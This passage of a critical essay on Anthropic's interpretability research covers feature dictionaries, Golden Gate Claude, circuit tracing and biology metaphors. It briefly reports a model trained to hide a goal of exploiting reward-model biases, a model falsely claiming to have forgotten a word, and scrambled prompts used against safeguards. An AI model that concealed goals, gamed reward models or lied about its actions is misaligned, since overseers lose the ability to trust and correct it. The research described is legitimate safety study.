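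Amodei adds that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Thirty million features would be 3% of a billion and 12 million would be 1.2%, so his conclusion that Anthropic has found "only a small fraction" holds with either number. The billion is much less certain. He doesn't explain how he arrived at it, and Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total. They thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, but weren't sure that a total was the right way to think about it.

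The researchers showed that their map was missing features for some things the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many areas, but even in the largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. To look for a concept's feature, they generally gave the model a phrase naming the concept, took the five most active features on the last token, had Claude describe them, and asked a person whether any description specifically identified the concept.

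The reconstructed activations can contain information that has no feature of its own. In the paper's example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The borough test therefore measures how many places have their own feature, like a name on a map, and the model may represent the others by combining features.

Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary with *N* active features had an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once in *N* tokens, or about once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. They would expect to need about a billion active features to find one for a concept that appears once in a billion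 tokens.

This is also why a complete map would take so much computation. The computation needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of entries times the number of training steps. If the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the number of steps must grow in proportion to the number of features, and the total computation grows with the square. Going from 12 million active features to a billion, an increase of about 83 times, would on these assumptions take roughly 7,000 times as much computation for one layer. The explainer's warning about cost is therefore well supported. Some reporters passed it on, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI interpretability research shines a light into the black box* quotes it in full.

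### Whether another surveyor would draw the same map

An incomplete map can still be accurate. Early maps of a coastline had blank stretches, which later surveyors could fill in because the coast was there whether or not anyone had drawn it. If features also exist independently of the dictionary that describes them, a larger dictionary should keep the features of a smaller one and add to them, and two dictionaries of the same size should largely agree.

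Anthropic's own results only partly resemble a change of scale. The small dictionary had one "San Francisco" feature, the medium one had two and the large one had eleven, much as a more detailed map divides a city into districts. But the medium and large dictionaries also had a group of features about earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the small one.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) systematically studied the effect of dictionary size in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They used two autoencoders from Gemma Scope and eight for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 entries. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some features reduced the error because the smaller dictionary had been missing their information. Others increased it because the smaller dictionary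 already contained the same information in another form.

The second group fits the map metaphor poorly. Some of its features resembled several features in the smaller dictionary at once, so the larger autoencoder had merged concepts as well as split them. Merging can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose a text mentions a blue square, and the model represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2α. A single "blue square" feature, pointing halfway between the two at strength √2, reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of about 1.41α. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, while a large one might have nine, one for each combination, and no feature for "blue" alone.

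To see whether this happened in practice, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the dictionary. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and that researchers should try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. Mapmakers also choose a scale to suit the user, but changing the scale doesn't normally merge towns in different counties.

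Researchers choose an autoencoder's size deliberately, but its features also depend on the random numbers from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only those numbers. They matched the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7, both for the directions that detect the feature and for those that rebuild the activations. For Pythia 160M, a small research model, and dictionaries of about 33,000 entries, 42% of features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, and dictionaries of 131,000 entries, 30% were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

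At least some of the features that failed to reappear were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its closest available match in the other autoencoder responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only that second autoencoder might never have found the citation pattern. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a set of features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a universal list of what the model "truly" uses. They also learned from Google DeepMind's team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed, so agreement among them would not show whether different seeds produce the same features.

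Outsiders can't repeat the test on Claude 3 Sonnet, which is proprietary, so it is unclear how unstable Anthropic's map is. Anthropic used the older design with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose found this design more stable than the newer TopK, which sets all but a fixed number of the most active features to zero. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with the older design found that more than 90% of features were shared. But those dictionaries were small, and in Paulo and Belrose's experiments the overlap fell as dictionaries grew. Anthropic's largest dictionary is 256 times the size of the one Paulo and Belrose trained for Llama.

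Other researchers think much of the instability can be fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on a language model. This figure is the average similarity of paired features, so it can't be compared directly with the 30%. It could mean that every pair is fairly similar, or that four-fifths of the pairs are identical and the rest unrelated. In an artificial setup with 16 known features, TopK autoencoders scored 0.97 for recovering them, against 0.63 for the older design, the reverse of Paulo and Belrose's ranking. But the researchers had given the autoencoder the right dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real language model.

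*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests which parts of the map people can rely on. It estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new training run. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of activations and the prediction of text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. As a group, however, they often covered the same small region of the space in each run. Two maps can therefore agree on a region but divide it into different features, and in that case neither set of divisions is a fact about the model.

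The dead features may also reflect the training method more than Claude. *Aligned Training* (2026) introduces a constraint that ties the direction used to detect a feature to the one used to rebuild it. In tests on several models, this reduced dead features to almost none and made the rest more consistent between runs. The subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility", indicates that the question is still open. On present evidence, common and influential features are most likely to reappear when a new autoencoder is trained, while the boundaries between finer concepts depend partly on how it is trained. Anthropic now applies the mapping metaphor to its past work, writing on its interpretability page that its "early work focused on mapping".

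### Golden Gate Claude

The "mind" in the explainer's title raises the question of agency, and Anthropic's most famous experiment made it harder to avoid. To amplify a feature, researchers hold it at a strength *s* of their choosing while the model runs. In the notation used earlier for sparse autoencoders, this changes the activations to

$$x' = x + (s - c)\,f,$$

where *c* is the strength the feature would have had and *f* is its direction. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues set *s* to ten times the highest value they had observed. Asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it had none. With the feature amplified, it answered that it was the bridge.

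Anthropic put this version online for 24 hours. According to the company's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would tell anyone who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and would write a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic described its intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, and stressed that it had not told the model to play a part or trained it on new text.

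The change is "surgical" in that it moves the activations in a single direction, but its effects are much broader than the word suggests. The bridge came up in reply to most queries. The change also affects neighbouring features, because they point in similar directions. If a neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the bridge feature, a push of 10 along the bridge direction moves the activations by 5 along the neighbour's direction.

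The experiment is strong evidence about the feature, because the researchers had labelled it from texts in which it was active, and when they switched it on in conversations where it normally wasn't, the output changed as the label predicted. An example with code is even clearer, and involves a feature that was active on functions that add numbers. When the researchers amplified it and asked what a function that multiplies 1 by 2 would return, the model changed its answer from 2 to 3 and explained that the function returned the sum. Neither experiment shows what its feature does at ordinary strengths, because amplifying a feature to five or ten times its observed maximum takes it outside the model's normal range.

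The explainer describes the bridge result as "an identity crisis even Hitchcock couldn't have imagined" and says that the model became "effectively obsessed". The second phrase is more defensible. An obsessed person keeps returning to one subject, as the model did, and "effectively" limits the comparison to behaviour. The comparison doesn't extend to the cause, because the model went on about the bridge only while the researchers held one quantity at a fixed value. Anthropic's brochure for business customers omits the qualifier and says "completely fixated", while Amodei wrote "obsessed" and compared such interventions to "zapping a precise part of someone's brain". An identity crisis would require the model to be troubled about what it is, but the answer that Anthropic quotes is a confident description of a bridge. VentureBeat went only slightly further with its headline, *Anthropic tricked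 Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*.

The paper uses such language too. When the researchers amplified a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself. They called this "unnerving" and said it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". They were more careful about the features that became active when someone asked the model about itself, which included ones for ghosts and souls, for being trapped, and for saying "I'm fine" without meaning it. They warned that none of this implies that the model is conscious or has malicious goals. A model might, for instance, use features for emotions while telling someone that it has no emotions.

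The "inner conflict" feature shows why the warning matters. The explainer only maps the feature's neighbours, but the paper reports an intervention on it. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. Just before this reply, the feature was active, as it is on stories about people in a quandary. When the researchers raised it to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Amplifying a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer. The inner conflict feature could be useful for detecting deception, but the experiment leaves open whether anything in the model resembles a conflict. The label can suggest that Claude was torn about lying, and McDermott's remedy is to use the feature's number, 1M/284095, instead.

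### The brochure's brain scans

Anthropic's brochure, which reuses "Mapping the mind of a large language model" as a heading, combines the map metaphor with the comparison to MRI and EEG scans mentioned earlier. It starts from the premise that nobody understands how language models work, just as neuroscientists are far from understanding the brain.

The comparison conveys that researchers can study a complicated system from measurements without having designed it, but it is misleading about where the difficulty lies. Neuroscientists struggle to get detailed measurements, because EEG electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of many neurons. Anthropic's researchers have a complete record of the model's activity but can't read it. They also choose how many features their dictionary will contain, and a brain scan involves no similar choice. A business customer who thinks of a brain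 scan would therefore have no reason to ask how many of the features were dead, or whether a second run would find the same ones.

The brochure also uses the medical comparison to suggest that interpretability could help Anthropic identify and reduce risks, as neuroscientists use their findings to address neurological disorders. It adds that interpretability could provide "an audit trail" for how a model arrived at a particular output. Anthropic presents these as future possibilities and says that the research is at an early stage. The paper states more bluntly that the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. An audit trail would also require more than a map, because it would have to show which features led to which others as the model produced a particular answer.

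## "AI microscope": circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing which features lead to which others as a model answers a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. Anthropic's explainer, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), presents the work as progress towards "a kind of AI microscope".

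OpenAI and Google DeepMind had used the microscope metaphor for tools that display neurons or features one at a time. Anthropic's researchers also wanted to see how features interact, so they replaced part of the model with a more readable substitute and traced the connections between its features.

### Building the substitute

A language model's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position in the text. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate these layers but not the model's attention heads. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activations it receives.

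In layer ℓ, the transcoder works out the strength *a* of each feature from the activations *x*, and then predicts the layer's output *ŷ*:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The weights *W*<sub>enc</sub> detect features and the weights *W*<sub>dec</sub> turn them into output. The sum makes the transcoder "cross-layer", because a feature detected in layer 3 can contribute to the output of layer 3 and every later layer. The version Lindsey and colleagues used for Haiku had 30 million features in total, a number they chose.

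The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often it produces the same next token as the original, using a small research model with 18 layers and a transcoder with 10 million features. To exclude easy cases, they counted only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. On these, the two models agreed 50% of the time. Haiku seems to be harder to imitate, with a transcoder reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the small model.

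A substitute that often gives a different answer can't be used to explain the original's answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original, record the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output at every layer and position, and add these differences back as fixed quantities. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed. Goodfire, an AI company that reimplemented the method, calls the uncorrected version the full replacement model and the corrected one the local replacement model.

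The local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on the prompt it was made for. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and differs from it increasingly farther away. For example, the line 2*x* − 1 has the same value and slope as *x*² at *x* = 1, but at *x* = 3 it gives 5 instead of 9. Researchers have to make the same change to both models and compare the results to find out whether the replacement works like the original.

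### From millions of arrows to a diagram

The attribution graph is a drawing of the local replacement model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, which the researchers call error nodes. An arrow from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where *a* is the strength of the source and *w* is the strength of the connection. With the attention patterns fixed, the arrows into a feature simply add up to its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature contributes 2 to a "say Austin" feature, a feature for capitals contributes 1.5 and an error node contributes 0.5. The total is 4, and an eighth of it has no explanation. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, because nobody knows what produced them. The procedure closely follows one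 by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, who used transcoders for circuit analysis in 2024.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. The researchers rescale the arrows, ignoring their signs, so that those into each node add up to 1. They then measure how much each node influences the output along paths of every length:

$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \cdots$$

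The first term counts direct arrows, the second counts paths of two arrows, and so on. If Dallas supplies half of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 0.4 of the input to Austin, the path through Texas adds 0.2 to the influence of Dallas on Austin. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, a threshold they chose by hand. This usually removes about nine nodes in ten. Removing more nodes makes the graph clearer, but the graph then explains less. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, the default graph with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

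In the last step, researchers label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones into "supernodes", which become the boxes in the published diagrams. In a prompt about an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", for instance, three features were active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers put them in one box. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough, and they concede that doing it by hand is somewhat subjective.

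Feature labels can also be wrong. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, a step toward such a sum. They found the mistake because they could check the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They point out that telling apart dozens of features related to refusal must be much harder.

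The microscope metaphor breaks down here because a microscope shows the specimen itself, however poorly, while an attribution graph shows a trained substitute that researchers have adjusted to match the original model's output. Lindsey and colleagues write that, like any microscope, their tools "are limited in what they can see". That caveat covers only what the graph leaves out, but a substitute can also contain steps that the original never takes. They acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper, calling the graphs hypotheses about the original model, and the explainer warns that some of the mechanisms may be artifacts of the tools.

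### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The paper's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku could have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" lead to a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" both lead to "say Austin". Other arrows go directly from Dallas to Austin.

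To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features became weaker, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

The researchers then made a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found California features where the Texas features had been. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't US states also worked, but the researchers had to activate them more strongly.

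The swap is good evidence that the Texas features affect the answer, because changing the state should have made no difference if Haiku had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The swap is weaker evidence of how much Haiku normally relies on the two-step route. The researchers typically suppress features by setting them below zero and activate new ones well above their usual strength, and changes that large could override a shortcut that matters in ordinary use.

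In the paper, the researchers conclude that two-step reasoning exists in the model alongside the shortcut. The explainer leaves out the shortcut and concludes that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", which presents the two routes as alternatives even though they operate together. It also describes the first group of features as representing "Dallas is in Texas", a complete statement, whereas the paper labels them "Texas".

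### Which interventions test a graph

Some experiments are almost certain to agree with the graph. Suppose that in the graph, feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C makes a certain word more likely. Researchers suppress A in the original model. To avoid counting the effect more than once, they calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the model run normally from there. The arrow from A to B is a product of fixed weights, and the experiment keeps the attention patterns at the values used to draw the arrow. B will therefore almost certainly weaken, and this is guaranteed if B is in the chosen layer or an earlier one.

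The effects on C and the word are a real test, because other mechanisms in the original model may overwhelm the predicted effect, or the path through B may exist only in the substitute model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the output. In the Dallas example, the answer "Sacramento" is not automatic, though the weakening of the Texas features may partly be.

Even the output tests are not very strict. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and checked only whether the effects went in the right direction. They also tried a range of layers and typically used the one with the largest effect. They acknowledge that the graphs provide much more detailed predictions than such experiments can check.

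Two broader tests gave mixed results. In the first, the researchers removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs had ranked all the effects correctly. In the second, they disturbed the small model and its local replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees). The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the changes. Transcoders with more features reconstructed the activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so adding features doesn't necessarily make the tool more faithful to the model.

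The training objective helps to explain why a transcoder can rebuild the right activations by the wrong route. For each active feature, it adds the penalty

$$\lambda \tanh\left(c \, \lVert W_{dec} \rVert \, a\right),$$

where *W*<sub>dec</sub> combines everything the feature writes to all later layers. As with the "blue square" feature, merging can lower the penalty. If the original works out Texas in one layer and Austin in a later one, two features at strength 1, each writing a contribution of length 1, incur 2λ tanh(*c*). A single Dallas feature that writes both contributions incurs only λ tanh(1.41*c*), which is always less. If it reconstructs the activations equally well, training favours it, and the intermediate step disappears from the graph.

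Ameisen and colleagues found something like this in a prompt that asks for the country that goes with Copenhagen. A graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but in the longer one, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

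### Where the graphs fail

A graph can show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it, because researchers copy the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". Haiku then predicts "Sally", much as the model in the "ABABA" example predicts "B". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how attention found that word. Researchers had already explained this in much simpler models, so in this case the new method explains less than earlier work did.

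The researchers had a similar problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. They investigated further and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions confirmed that these affected the model's answer. They could only guess at the rest. They call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases where the important computation happens in attention.

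Error nodes cause a different kind of failure. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, but the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They suggest that such text is too unlike the transcoder's training data. People trying to get around a model's safeguards are among the most likely to write this way, so the method can be weakest on the prompts a safety team would most want to study.

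By default, the graphs also show only active features. When the important step is one feature keeping another inactive, researchers have to guess which of the millions of inactive features to add to the graph.

### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the paper's examples "success cases" and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and add that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A successful example proves that a mechanism exists in at least one context. The researchers suspect that similar mechanisms operate more widely but say they can't guarantee it.

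In the explainer, Anthropic acknowledges that even on short, simple prompts the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation", and that people need a few hours to understand the circuits in a prompt of only tens of words. But it leaves out how often the method works. According to the paper, about three attempts in four produce no satisfying picture. Someone who reads only the explainer could reasonably believe that researchers can put any short prompt under the microscope and see part of what is happening.

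Lindsey and colleagues say that the rough figure of a quarter is hard to quantify precisely. They judged for themselves which results were "satisfying", and the prompts they tried were not a random sample of what people ask Claude. Readers can still see from the figure that there were failures as well as the successes presented.

On its own, the microscope metaphor can suggest much more than the researchers achieved. They reconstruct the computation behind a chosen token and then spend an hour or more working out what the resulting graph means, but IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that they are watching Claude's internal processes "unfold in real time". The same article quotes Emmanuel Ameisen, first author on *Circuit Tracing*, as saying, "There's still much we can't see."

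### Judging a microscope by its discoveries

Lindsey and colleagues defend their selective approach. They believe qualitative case studies are the best way to judge the method, just as a microscope's usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible. A microscope that produces a clear image of one slide in four could still transform biology, provided those images are accurate and show something new.

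Accuracy is the easier condition to check, because researchers can intervene in the original model. The Dallas example does well on accuracy but is less impressive as a discovery, since earlier studies had already found evidence of multi-step reasoning in language models. It serves more as a test of the method, like viewing a familiar specimen to check that a new microscope works.

The researchers report that many of their results surprised them. For example, they had set out to show that Haiku didn't plan its rhymes in advance and found evidence that it did. They admit that they neither registered their expectations beforehand nor ran a blinded comparison with other methods, and they call their judgement of novelty subjective. They argue that simpler tools, such as linear probes, can test a hypothesis once someone has thought of it, but thinking of it is often the hard part. This is a convincing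 defence of circuit tracing as a source of hypotheses, and it agrees with the experience of Google DeepMind's team with sparse autoencoders.

It doesn't work for safety inspections, where what matters is how often the method misses something. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden mechanism, and that the method would reveal it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If researchers look and find nothing, the chance falls only to

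$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.75}{0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9} \approx 7.7\%.$$

Nobody has measured such a detection rate, so the numbers are only an illustration, but Lindsey and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They write that there is "a very significant likelihood" of missing the computation that matters for safety, and that finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. In the explainer, Anthropic says that tracing Claude's reasoning "opens up new possibilities for auditing AI systems", and that the methods might help with "future refinement", but doesn't mention that a clean result would currently be weak evidence of safety.

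### What other users found

Haiku is proprietary too, so outsiders couldn't repeat the experiments on it. In May 2025, Anthropic published software for making attribution graphs of open models. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output, a qualification missing from the phrase "tracing the thoughts". The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes a graph, displays it, and lets users change features to see whether the output changes as expected. It first supported small models from Google and Meta. People can also use it through the website Neuronpedia, where they have made more than 7,000 graphs.

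Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations, reviewed the first replications. The review is only partly independent, since several people who wrote the original papers took part. It reports that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, along with the uninterpretable components and missing pieces.

The Dallas result also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features, again with shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. Anthropic's Gemma graphs used Google DeepMind's transcoders, which each approximate a single layer, so the two-step route and the shortcut are unlikely to be specific to one model or to the cross-layer design.

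Users have also made new findings. Hanna and Mueller studied how a small Llama model from Meta handles fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". They found features that track where a clause ends, and changing these features altered how the model continued the sentence. Defending the microscope requires results of this kind, which identify a specific mechanism and support it with an intervention.

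Other comparisons were less favourable. Goodfire made a graph for GPT-2 completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer has to be greater than 11. Researchers had already studied this mechanism by other means, and the graph showed a somewhat different overall picture. Some of its features helped with the task, including one that was active only for years ending in numbers near 11 and favoured larger numbers. Another favoured even numbers after odd ones, which is no use for the task. Goodfire thought the features were probably narrow because of how sparse transcoders learn.

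Addition is the clearest example of a graph that misses the structure of the original model. Kantamneni and Tegmark present evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Instead of a helix, attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits, like entries in a lookup table. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. A transcoder can therefore match the model's answers on many prompts and still give a misleading picture of how the model represents numbers in general.

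They also describe each graph as an "execution trace", a record of one run of a program. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Ameisen and colleagues had encountered the same difficulty with a much simpler task. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a true "say 'during'" feature, one active on all twelve, but found none.

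Researchers have since proposed an extension that includes the attention computations missing from the original graphs, but nobody had reproduced it on open models at the time of the review.

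## "The biology of a large language model": growth, evolution and talk of thinking

The title *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Lindsey and colleagues gave their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, likens the model itself to a living thing. This goes further than comparing the research tools to a microscope, since microscopes are also used to study nonliving things such as crystals. Anthropic repeated the biology metaphor in its explainer, which offers readers "a tour of AI biology" and cites neuroscience's long study of "the messy insides of thinking organisms".

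### Simple rules, intricate mechanisms

The argument for the metaphor starts with evolution, which has simple basic principles but has produced extremely intricate organisms over billions of years. Language models likewise come from simple training algorithms and have intricate mechanisms. If the comparison holds, researchers can learn little about how a model works from how developers trained it, just as nobody could deduce the kidney from the principle of natural selection. Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it is still looking for the right abstractions. They expect case studies to help the field progress, as descriptive science helped biology before many of its conceptual breakthroughs.

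Interpretability research has alternated between description and theory. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues developed a theory of superposition using tiny artificial networks, and researchers then trained sparse autoencoders to find the directions the theory predicted.

Some findings resemble those of natural history. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have seen models use different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that seem arbitrary, and have found many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing. A programmer would probably have written one procedure and reused it. Lindsey and colleagues note that the two routes from Dallas to Austin, one direct and one through Texas, form a "coherent feedforward loop", a pattern biologists often find in living systems.

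"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also compares features to cells. It hypothesizes that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of organisms. Olah and colleagues had borrowed the same idea from Schwann, but the newer paper warns readers not to take the analogy too literally, because cells are well defined, while the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy" and changes as the tools improve. The warning is justified. Biologists with different microscopes can agree on how many cells there are in a drop of pond water, but when Anthropic enlarged the dictionary of features it had extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature became eleven.

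### Evolution, growth and gradient descent

The algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters is a form of gradient descent. For each parameter θ, it calculates how the prediction error *L* would change if θ increased slightly, and then moves θ a small step the other way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Developers choose η, the size of the step. Like evolution, gradient descent builds up small changes without a blueprint, and it can keep an awkward arrangement as long as it works. But unlike gradient descent, evolution involves no calculation of which changes would help. Mutations arise whether or not they help, and a helpful one spreads because the organisms that carry it leave more offspring.

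Evolution and growth are also different processes, although people use both to describe training.

| | Evolution of a species | Growth of a plant | Training of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Genes of earlier generations | A seed with inherited genes | Random parameters |
| Source of each change | Mutation, helpful or not | Genes, soil and weather | A calculation of what would reduce the error |
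| Who sets the goal | Nobody | Nobody, though a gardener picks the variety | Developers |

Language models don't reproduce or have to survive, and this matters most for agency. An organism has to find food and avoid injury, and its needs are part of the reason we can say what it wants. A language model doesn't need to eat, and its parameters change because the change reduces an error, not because networks with the old values died out. A model might still acquire goals during training, or act to protect itself, but researchers would have to show this by experiment, because calling the model an organism isn't evidence for it.

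Researchers can also access every part of a model, which biologists can't do with a living animal. They can run the same model on the same text as often as they like, and they can copy activations from one run into another, which Quanta Magazine compares to copying and pasting mental states.

### "Grown more than built"

Dario Amodei wrote in a 2025 essay on interpretability that Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In* and a co-founder of Anthropic, is fond of saying that AI systems are grown more than they are built. In Quanta Magazine's account of training, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg makes a similar point with the example of a tomato plant.

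The saying that models are grown is accurate about mechanisms, since nobody at Anthropic wrote a component for rhymes, but misleading about responsibility. Developers choose the architecture, the text, the objective and the behaviour they reward in later training, whereas a gardener doesn't design a tomato's anatomy or decide what counts as success for the plant.

One of Anthropic's own examples shows how the word "reluctant" can obscure such choices by making a result of training sound like a character trait. Its researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the auxiliary models that score answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. Anthropic's explainer says that the model was "reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly". According to the paper, the model behaved this way because the researchers had penalised it during training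 for mentioning the biases.

The effects of that training were easy to find inside the model. A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short dialogues that Lindsey and colleagues tried, whatever the subject. When they presented the same sentences without the dialogue format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. They think the training had tied the goal to the character of the assistant. Unlike a trait that occurs naturally in a tomato, this one was put there by people.

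### "Plans": the rabbit poem

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the word "rabbit" back through an attribution graph, they found important parts of the circuit at the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. A model that writes one token at a time could instead start the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end, which is what the researchers had expected.

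The interventions support this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The injection worked only at the line break, not at any other token they tried. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable, and in that sense "like" was part of the plan. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model used a transition that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

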